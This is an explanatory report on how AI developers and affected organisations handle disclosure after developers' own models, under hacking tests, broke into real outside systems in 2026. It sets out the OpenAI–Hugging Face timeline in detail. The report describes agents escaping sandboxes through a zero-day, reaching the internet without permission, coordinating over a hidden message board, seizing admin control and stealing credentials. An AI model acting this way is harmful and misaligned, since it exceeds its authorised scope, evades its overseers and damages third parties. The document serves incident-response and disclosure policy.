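# Disclosure and joint response when an AI developer's own model attacks another organisation

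## When an AI developer's own model breaks into another organisation

Companies that build large AI models test them for hacking ability before release. In 2026 several of these tests spilled out of the laboratory: the model under test went past the practice targets and broke into the computers of a real organisation that had no part in the exercise. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed cases of their own over the following two months. Agents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also took aim at real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* set out. (An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a command line, and carries out a task in many steps on its own.)

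After such a break-in, the developer is in an unusual position because it has access to the model responsible, has a written record of nearly everything the model did, and may know about the intrusion before the victim does. There is much less agreement about what the developer and others involved should do next than about how to respond to criminals or software bugs.

### Why developers test models for hacking

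A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software is useful to both network defenders and attackers, so a developer wants to know how strong this ability is before releasing the model to the public. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes measuring the capability first, then designing safeguards to match. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for testing and dates the company's first such tests, which used a set of 40 challenges, to February 2025.

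The tests have since become more urgent. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk*, 2025). In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share their products with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). More testing by outsiders is therefore likely.

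A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester builds a small network of fictional machines, hides a piece of secret information (the flag) on one of them, and tells the model to break in and fetch it. Irregular, an evaluation contractor (a firm that builds or runs tests of a developer's models), describes a more elaborate exercise in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in which the model helps a malicious employee reach a company's production database without getting caught. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

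Developers train the models they sell to refuse certain requests, and separate filter programs, called classifiers, detect and block misuse. These protections interfere with capability tests. If a filter stops the model at the third step, the tester learns that the filter works but not what the model could have done at the thirtieth. Developers also have reason to plan for filters failing or being removed. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it retrained the model as an attacker might, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get from it.

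So testers switch protections off, though to different degrees. OpenAI ran the models in the Hugging Face case without its production classifiers and with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Anthropic left out the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the models' safety training. AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can disable the developers' filters and did so. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it later found, and OpenAI holds that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Both companies are judging their own products. If they are right, switching off the protections made the tests informative but also removed safeguards that would have blocked or flagged the behaviour.

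Isolation is supposed to make up for that. A sandbox is a computing environment separate from the developer's internal infrastructure and the public internet, so that an attack launched inside it can hit only practice machines. Complete separation is hard to maintain, partly because models need software packages. OpenAI's sandbox let them fetch packages through an internal relay. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is at times critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. AISI deliberately gave its agents open access so that they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

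### What counts as such an event

The event can be defined as a model, run by its developer or by a contractor on the developer's behalf, entering an outside organisation's systems without permission and without any human having ordered it to. The originating developer is the company whose model did this, whether or not the company is at fault. The affected organisation is the one whose systems, accounts or data the model entered, changed or disrupted.

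The condition about human orders needs some care, because in these tests a human did order the model to attack something, though nobody ordered it to attack the real organisation. Anthropic concedes that setting a model a capture-the-flag task means telling it to attack some other system.

The definition also does not depend on why the model went astray. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. It regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (roughly, a failure of the model's own aims and restraint). OpenAI's models found their own way out of the sandbox. This difference is important for preventing the next event, but it matters little, at least on the first day, to an organisation with an intruder in its database.

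Criminal misuse of a released model is a different case, because a person chooses the victim and the developer supplies the tool. ITPro reported that OpenAI has described attempts by criminals to automate malware campaigns with its models and has banned accounts over suspicious activity. In such cases, the developer may hold useful records, but its own operations did not cause the attack.

A flaw in an AI product is a different kind of case. In 2025 security researchers found three vulnerabilities in Google's Gemini products that could have exposed users' data, and Google patched them after the researchers disclosed them, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a software flaw and its vendor agree on a fix before anyone publishes details, is meant for cases like this. It relies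 on an outsider informing the developer, whereas after a break-in by its own model, the developer has to inform the organisation that was attacked.

The definition also excludes theft from the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). In such a case the developer is a victim, and anything the intruders then do with the model is a human act.

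A single event can still fall into more than one of these categories. OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its vendor when someone first exploits it. OpenAI therefore had a vulnerability to report to one company and a break-in to report to another.

The AISI case is borderline. AISI is a public body that tests models for its own purposes rather than as a developer's contractor. AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed and that its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm, so the case is closer to a near miss, an event that could have harmed an outside organisation but did not. It still belongs with the others because the targets were real and somebody had to tell them.

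### The cases of 2026

Most of the table comes from accounts by the organisations that ran the tests. The Meta entry is based on the company's statement as reported in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The Google entry is based on Constantin's (2026) *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. OpenAI appears twice because it later described a second case, separate from the one involving Hugging Face, in a post on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026).

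| Case | What happened | Made public | Who detected it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Models left OpenAI's sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | 16 July by Hugging Face, with the source unknown; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI separately, on 19 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests in Irregular's environment. | 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | Anthropic |
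| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | A model broke into a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target. | 4 August | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI |
| AISI | Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models targeted real people and organisations. | By 4 August | AISI's security team, on 28 July | AISI |
| Meta | A model hacked an outside organisation during a test by Irregular. | 5 August | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | CBS News; Constantin |
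| Google | Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests by Irregular. | 18 September | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | Constantin |

Irregular and Anthropic count the events differently. Irregular maintains that the disclosures about its environment all refer to one underlying issue, which began in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes three scenarios and three victims. Both give unintended internet access as the main cause, but their accounts are otherwise not easy to reconcile. The number of victims is more useful than the number of events for deciding whom to notify.

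Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents caused by different failures, and that a lack of monitoring was common to them all. That slightly overstates the problem, because AISI's general security monitoring did raise the alarm, although AISI accepts that it had nothing purpose-built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

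### Who is involved, and what each party knows at the start

The originating developer starts with the best evidence but may not realise it has any. Its main record is the transcript of each run, which contains the model's prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing 141,006 past runs, six of which had reached an outside organisation. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended. Even with a full transcript, a developer can't easily tell how sensitive the stolen data was or what else the victim's network connects to.

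The affected organisation has logs, alerts and perhaps damaged machines, but does not know who the intruder is. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached when it published on 30 July had noticed nothing.

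Intermediaries are outside services or accounts that the model used on its way to an affected organisation. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services. The models used one as a relay and another for storage. To the service, the model's access may look like a customer logging in. The service and the account's owner are separate parties, and each may need to be notified.

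An evaluation contractor knows how it set up the test. If it works for several developers, it can also see that the same fault has occurred more than once, which none of them can see alone. Irregular was in this position, but it learned of the problem only after Anthropic had found it. Irregular explains that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. A contractor also has clients to protect. On 7 August the journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that the firm would not say whether other clients had been affected. Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

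A software vendor becomes involved when the model has exploited a flaw in its product. In OpenAI's case the vendor was JFrog, which made the package relay inside the sandbox. Such a vendor does not at first know about the flaw, and its other customers may be running the same software.

A coordinator is a neutral body, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, that passes information between the parties and helps set dates. It has only the information that others bring to it. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Irregular's mentions a coordinator, though Irregular calls for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate.

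Regulators, police and national cyber security agencies also mostly depend on a report from someone else. In the AISI case, the National Cyber Security Centre received a briefing on the day of detection, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### The four duties at issue

No party has all the facts at the start, so the first duty is to notify the affected organisation and any intermediaries quickly enough for them to shut the intruder out. Shutting it out often requires credential rotation, which means replacing passwords, keys and tokens so that stolen copies stop working. When a developer and its contractor both know about the attack, they also have to agree which of them will notify the others.

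The developer has a duty to preserve the record of what its model did and to share it with the people who need it. A victim wants the transcript to learn what the model took, but the transcript may also contain details that would expose the victim or others if it spread. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants a framework for sharing transcripts in place before an incident.

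Anthropic and Google have handled public disclosure differently. Anthropic published its account three days after notifying the organisations concerned. Google believed its case did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Repair means removing what the model left behind, closing the security holes it used and possibly paying for the damage. Some practical work has begun. AISI, for example, worked with the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove what an agent had left there. It is still unclear who, if anyone, will pay for damage. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action against them, and none of the four responded.

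## What disclosure and incident-handling standards already require

Before 2026, security teams already had detailed rules for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which covers the discovery of a flaw in somebody's software, and incident response, which covers an intrusion into somebody's systems. A break-in by a developer's own model is an intrusion and may also expose a software flaw, so both sets of rules are relevant. They fit imperfectly because the people who wrote them mostly pictured a helpful outsider reporting a flaw or a hostile one breaking in.

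### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, step by step

CVD starts when a finder, often an independent researcher, notices a weakness in a product that another company, the vendor, makes or maintains. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), describes what follows as a loop in which people keep asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left to tell.

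The finder of a vulnerability sends the vendor a private report, with enough documentation for the vendor to check the problem. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, recommends that vendors publish a security email address or web page for these reports. The vendor then acknowledges the report, because a finder who hears nothing may publish the details before a fix exists.

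The vendor next verifies the report by trying to reproduce the flaw. This can be slow because, as CERT/CC notes in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure*, some reports leave out information the vendor needs and others describe problems it already knows about. If the report is valid, the development team then has to prioritise it against its other work.

If the flaw is real, the vendor writes and tests a fix. It also has to work out who else uses the same component, which nobody did for years with a flaw called httpoxy. According to FIRST, httpoxy was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered several times, but no one investigated its effect on related web software until an exploit turned up in real use in 2016. That investigation produced 14 separate entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

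While this work goes on, the finder and vendor agree on a publication date. Until then they keep the details from the public, an arrangement called an embargo. On that date, the vendor releases the fix with an advisory that describes the problem and tells users what to do. Many users are slow to install the fix.

### The international standards

ISO and IEC, which jointly issue international computing standards, divide this process between two documents. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, namely receiving reports and publishing information about fixes. ISO confirmed this second edition in 2024, so it is still current, but now lists it as due for revision.

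ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers what happens inside the vendor between those two points. The current edition applies to vendors, but a working draft of the third edition, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, would apply to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities. That change could be useful here because an AI developer whose model exploits another company's product is handling a vulnerability without being its vendor.

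The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5895, *Cybersecurity — Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* (2022), applies both standards to cases with several vendors. It covers the stages of preparation, receipt, verification, development of a fix, release and the period after release. It also distinguishes the vendor that coordinates the response from vendors that depend on the flawed component or can reduce the flaw's effects.

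The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced its breach. The guidance is for suppliers who want to receive researchers' reports and fix the flaws in them. Like the ISO documents, it concerns weaknesses in products. It does not cover a company's obligations to another organisation whose systems its product has already entered.

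### How long an embargo lasts

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. (In its instructions to vendors, CERT/CC counts from its first attempt to contact them.) It considers 45 days hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. But it also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix. In its experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

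Changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system justify a longer disclosure period, while an especially serious threat or evidence of exploitation will likely shorten it. Before publication, CERT/CC shares the details with people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including people at critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk.

FIRST asks for a "reasonable" embargo without specifying a number of days, provided there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public or being actively exploited. It also describes a middle course, in which a vendor or finder announces that a flaw exists, which product it affects and how bad the consequences could be, but withholds anything that would help someone exploit it. The OpenSSL project did roughly this on 28 April 2016, when it gave users five days' notice that fixes for several serious defects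 would arrive on 3 May.

### Vultron and the state of a case

A case's progress is hard to track when several parties are involved. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, proposed a formal protocol for tracking it. The protocol models each participant as three interacting state machines, each a set of possible conditions with rules for moving between them.

The first machine tracks how the participant handles the report. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) labels the stages intake, validation, prioritisation, action and closure. One vendor may be working on a fix while another has put the same report aside. The second machine tracks the embargo, which can be absent, proposed, active, under revision or over. As CERT/CC explains in *Message Types*, each participant has its own report status, but the whole case has only one embargo.

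The third machine records whether the vendor knows of the flaw, whether a fix is ready, whether the fix has been deployed, whether the public knows of the flaw, whether a working exploit is public and whether attacks have occurred. Some vendors can write a fix but can't install it on customers' systems, so CERT/CC gives them a shorter path through these states.

This list includes whether attacks have occurred, but not whether the victims know about them. The omission does little harm in ordinary CVD, because a finder seldom knows who the victims are. It matters more in the 2026 incidents, where a developer with a transcript of the attack may know exactly who they are.

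*Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, also from CERT/CC, advises starting early with a small group, accepting the earliest embargo end date that anyone proposes, and then discussing whether to revise it. New participants should accept the existing embargo before seeing the report. If the participants can't agree, they may bring in a neutral coordinator to lead the case.

### Incident response

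Incident response starts from an intrusion. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main US reference. It replaced a 2012 guide and is voluntary for private organisations. ISO/IEC 27035 is the corresponding international series on managing information security incidents.

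The 2012 guide described a cycle in which teams prepare, detect and analyse incidents, contain them and recover, then review what happened. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues spread the work across all of an organisation's security risk management and advise sharing lessons as soon as they emerge.

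Several of their recommendations apply well to a break-in by a model. They use a definition of an incident from US law that covers anything that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", and it does not require the intruder to be human or malicious. They recommend that organisations preserve the integrity and origin of incident records. They also recommend a way for outsiders to report possible incidents. Their example, which could happen to an AI developer, is a caller who claims that one of the organisation's own machines is attacking the caller's systems.

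The guide separates four kinds of communication that people often confuse. Coordination takes place among the people working on the incident. Notification is a formal message to affected people, partners or regulators. Public communication includes answering the press. Information sharing is usually voluntary and helps other organisations defend themselves. A developer may have to notify the affected organisation immediately while having good reason to withhold some details from the press.

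### What an embargo is for

An embargo makes sense because, until a fix exists, the details of a flaw help attackers far more than they help most users. Secrecy protects more when fewer attackers know about the flaw. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, describes the accepted rule in cybersecurity, which is that a flaw can be widely publicised if it is widely known among attackers, but is better kept secret until there are patches if very few people know about it.

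That reasoning doesn't justify keeping the attack secret from the affected organisation. The harm has already happened, and the organisation can close accounts, rotate credentials and look for whatever the model left behind without waiting for anyone's patch. If nobody tells it, stolen passwords keep working. CVD also supports prompt notification. The affected organisation resembles the vendor because it can close the hole, and CERT/CC forwards reports to vendors "as soon as practical".

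Incident responders sometimes delay on purpose. Nelson and colleagues describe teams that divert an intruder into a sealed environment to watch it, and warn that the intruder may use the extra time to get further. A developer has less reason to take this risk because it can stop the run and read the transcript. It does need time to check that the intrusion was real and to identify whose system the model entered, but a preliminary check is enough for a first warning, which can state what remains uncertain.

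Public disclosure, by contrast, could draw other intruders if the affected organisation has not yet closed the entry point. If the model got in through a flaw in a widely used product, publishing the details could also expose every other customer. OpenAI's zero-day in JFrog's software raised this problem. A short embargo on technical details can then protect people who have not been harmed.

Under CVD, FIRST and CERT/CC both treat active exploitation as a reason to shorten or abandon an embargo. That rule could mislead after a model breaks in through a software flaw, even though the flaw has been exploited. The rule is based on the assumption that the attacker is hostile and will strike again. In these incidents the attacker was a model under test that its developer could switch off, so one contained attack is weak evidence that criminals know about the flaw.

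The embargo should still last only as long as the vendor needs to produce a fix or a workaround, even though the exploiter was only a test model. CERT/CC cautions that if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can too. That applies with some force to a flaw that a model found, since other people may soon be running models of similar ability.

Silence also creates a risk that rarely arises in ordinary CVD, because a fault in a test environment may be present at other laboratories, as in the Irregular case, and some victims may not have been identified yet. FIRST's middle course works well here, since a developer can announce early that its model reached outside systems during a test, give the dates and what others should look for, and leave out how the model got in.

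### One company in several roles

CVD also depends on the finder and the vendor being separate. The vendor controls the fix, but it cannot keep the flaw secret alone because the finder can publish it. A limit such as CERT/CC's 45 days puts pressure on the vendor because someone outside the vendor is prepared to publish once the deadline passes.

When a developer's own model breaks into another organisation, the developer may be the attacker, the main witness and the holder of the best evidence. It may also be the only party that has noticed the incident, as Anthropic was with two of its victims, in which case nobody else can set a deadline for disclosure. FIRST says that an attacker typically wants both the flaw and the attack to stay hidden. A developer is unlikely to share a criminal's motives, and several did come forward in 2026. But it still has its reputation and possible legal claims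 to consider, so its opinion that disclosure can wait deserves less weight than a disinterested finder's would.

Some of the rules become perverse when the developer applies them to its victim. CERT/CC advises asking newcomers to accept the embargo first, which is reasonable when a vendor joins a case about a shared component. A developer that demanded the same promise before describing an intrusion would be withholding a warning to obtain silence about its own conduct. CERT/CC also lets participants delay telling a vendor with a short disclosure period. In its example, a vendor that publishes within seven days joins a three-week embargo only after two weeks. An organisation can't wait two weeks to learn that another company's model is in its database, even if it usually publishes promptly.

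The developer can repair its sandbox and the affected organisation can close the hole, but neither step changes the model's behaviour. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that CVD needs substantial changes before it can handle flaws in machine learning models. One reason is that a model has no clean boundary between exploited and unexploited states, and correcting it may mean retraining it or redefining what it is for. They proposed a parallel process in which an independent panel settles disputes about whether a behaviour counts as a flaw. Whether a break-in counts as a flaw needs less debate, but retraining could take months, and warnings to victims should not wait for it.

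### Which rules carry over

The verdicts in this table follow from the differences above and concern a developer's dealings with the affected organisation and the public. If the model also exploited a flaw in a third company's software, the developer should report the flaw to that company through ordinary CVD.

| Existing rule | Source | Verdict | After a break-in by a developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
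| Publish a security contact and acknowledge every message | FIRST | Unchanged | Both sides need to reach each other quickly. |
| Take outsiders' reports of attacks from your systems seriously | Nelson and colleagues | Unchanged | A belief that the test was sealed off is no reason to dismiss the report. |
| Preserve the integrity and origin of records | Nelson and colleagues | Unchanged | This covers the developer's transcripts and the affected organisation's logs. |
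| Choose one lead if several coordinators are involved | FIRST | Unchanged | The affected organisation should not have to reconcile conflicting instructions. |
| Confirm that a report is valid before acting on it | CERT/CC | Needs changing | Repeating the attack is out of the question, so the parties compare transcripts with logs. The first warning goes out before they finish. |
| Publish after 45 days by default | CERT/CC | Needs changing | A deadline can limit silence towards the public. It can't justify any delay towards the affected organisation. |
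| Give partial notice before full details | FIRST | Needs changing | The notice describes the event and signs of intrusion, and need not name the affected organisation. |
| Restrict incident records to authorised staff | Nelson and colleagues | Needs changing | The affected organisation needs the parts that concern it. |
| Accept the embargo before seeing the report | CERT/CC | Fails | The warning must come without conditions. |
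| Hold details back from parties that must pass them to a government | CERT/CC | Fails | An affected organisation with legal reporting duties needs the facts sooner. |
| Avoid legal action as far as possible | FIRST | Fails | The rule protects researchers who report flaws. An organisation that has suffered a break-in may have a legitimate claim. |

The standards fail here only where they treat the affected organisation as a partner in managing somebody else's secret. Their rules about keeping records and answering messages still apply because they don't depend on who attacked whom.

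### Does ordinary breach response already cover this?

A security manager could reasonably object that an intrusion by an AI model needs no new rules because it can be handled like any other. The affected organisation follows its incident plan, the developer follows its own, and the law determines who must be told.

An affected organisation can use the NIST guide (Nelson et al.) almost as it stands. Its definition of an incident fits this kind of attack, and so do its recommendations on containment, evidence and reports from outside. Nelson and colleagues also observe that a service provider may be able to use one customer's incident to protect the others, which applies to an evaluation contractor with several clients. Contracts should state whether the provider may share sanitised information for that purpose.

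The guide by Nelson and colleagues is harder for the developer to apply. It recommends notifying affected third parties in line with regulatory, legal and contractual requirements, but a company that a model reached by accident will often have no contract with the developer. If no law requires notification either, the developer could fully follow this recommendation and tell the victim nothing. The guide also recommends preparing ways to coordinate with affected parties in advance, which helps, but it doesn't specify what the developer must tell an organisation it had never dealt with.

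Detection is also difficult because the guide relies on monitoring for unauthorised or unusual activity, which a hacking test produces by design. The developer needs a way to check whether the target was real, and a general incident plan is unlikely to include one.

The incident may also reach the wrong team. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes "a clear attacker-victim topology", in which a malicious actor exploits a system and its operator suffers the harm, while safety reporting deals with harm that an AI system does to people outside it. The paper mentions the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents but places them outside its main subject, attacks on agents. The developer can therefore see a safety failure with no malicious actor in the same event that the affected organisation is handling as a security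 breach. The essay on the OECD's site calls for clear paths for escalating safety incidents to security staff. Without one, a developer might spend the first day studying the model's behaviour when it should be warning the people whose passwords the model took.

It is no easier for the attacked organisation to report to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belonged to AI companies and accepted reports only about their own products, and three of those four accepted only vulnerability reports. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had broken in, so it could not have known which company's form to use. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. They designed the FLARE-AI system so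 that a reporter can send one report to several developers and coordinators at once, which would help an organisation that can describe the intruder but can't name its developer.

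## Finding out that the attacker is your own model

A developer can't warn anyone until somebody on its staff realises that the intruder in another company's systems came from one of its own test runs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI realised this nine days after the intrusion began. Its security tools had raised an alarm two weeks before the intrusion, and an internal team had seen warning signs a month before that.

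### The order of work

The investigation starts when someone notices behaviour that doesn't fit the test. A security tool may flag it, a researcher may come across it in a transcript, or a server may crash. Such behaviour is hard to notice in a busy laboratory. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once and that employees can struggle to monitor them all, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

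Next, the responder has to decide whether the activity has left the test environment. The responder should keep looking even after tracing the strange traffic to a hacking test, because the model may have reached a machine, account or network that it had no permission to use.

If nobody can rule that out quickly, the developer should stop the runs before investigating, because a run that continues may do more damage to an organisation that never agreed to take part. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time and perhaps delays a release.

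When staff stop a run, they need to save the transcripts, the network logs and any files that the model stored elsewhere before they clean or rebuild anything. Those records may be the only link between the run and a victim.

The developer can then compare its records with intrusions that other organisations have reported. It should look for matching accounts, addresses, stolen credentials and times. When a company reports a break-in by an unknown AI agent, every developer that was running hacking tests at the time of the break-in also has reason to search its logs.

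### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest chronology. In May, agents in the company's training runs began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, the JFrog package relay inside the sandbox. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the relay to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

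On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the relay. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face intrusion. They also recognised that the agents were using the relay as a message board and to move through the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

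Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, but its wording varies. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have".

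Neither document explains why the staff let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that the technical report contains no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. The outside reviewers did not explain the decision either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The reviewers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), give a slightly wider scope in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, starting on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

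Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the relay. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took the relay offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

This repaired the compromised server competently but left the larger problem in place. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. One team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June, but the people who could have kept the tests switched off did not have this information. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents got back onto the public internet.

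OpenAI may also have underestimated its models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models now have so many capabilities that people can lose track of any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Someone who doubts that a model can escape its sandbox will see little urgency in an alert like the one on 27 June.

The company had also received a more general warning. On 29 September The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of the article, in which the executives reply that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that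 no new security measures followed comes from anonymous workers. If their account is right, the decision on 27 June seems to reflect how the company was working at the time more than one person's error.

### The intrusion and the match

On 9 July the agents entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and made it their base for further attacks. They broke into Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not know any of this was happening.

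Hugging Face noticed the break-in because its AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, when the model behind it was still unknown.

OpenAI was still running ExploitGym at that point. From 13 to 19 July, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network.

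On 17 July OpenAI, thinking it might be a victim, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Other accounts date this first contact differently. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Four sources, including Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the companies did not communicate until 20 July. The people investigating the break-in may never have heard about a routine customer enquiry, which would explain most of the disagreement.

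At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package relay. Investigators traced it to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face. The agents' attack on OpenAI itself had triggered the alert, and OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, there might have been no alert.

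The link between OpenAI's models and the attack on Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in somebody's account at an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package relay. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible.

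Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the discovery. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters, as relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, reported that OpenAI suspected its own agent only after Hugging Face's announcement and found the evidence in its logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly reported that OpenAI staff did not realise there had been a second break-out until Hugging Face's disclosure. The timestamp of the alert supports OpenAI's claim that its own tool caught something, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to learn what it was.

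### How long it took

The dates and times in this table come from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI gives no clock time for the match on 20 July, so the last interval is approximate.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access through the relay, 26 May | Start of the Hugging Face intrusion, 11 July | About six and a half weeks |
| Alert after which the run continued, 27 June | Start of the intrusion, 11 July | Two weeks |
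| Hacking tests resume, 7 July | Start of the intrusion, 11 July | Four days |
| Start of the intrusion, 11 July | Hugging Face learns whose model it was, 20 July | Nine days |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | Hugging Face learns whose model it was, 20 July | Four days |
| OpenAI's last alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's last alert, 19 July | Hugging Face learns whose model it was, 20 July | About one day |

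A day from alert to match is fast and reflects well on the people who worked through that night, but counting from the alert gives the most flattering figure. The nine days matter more for Hugging Face, because for most of that time it was defending itself against an unknown attacker who might have come back. The figure rises to eleven days if the count starts on 9 July, when the agents took over their base at Modal's customer.

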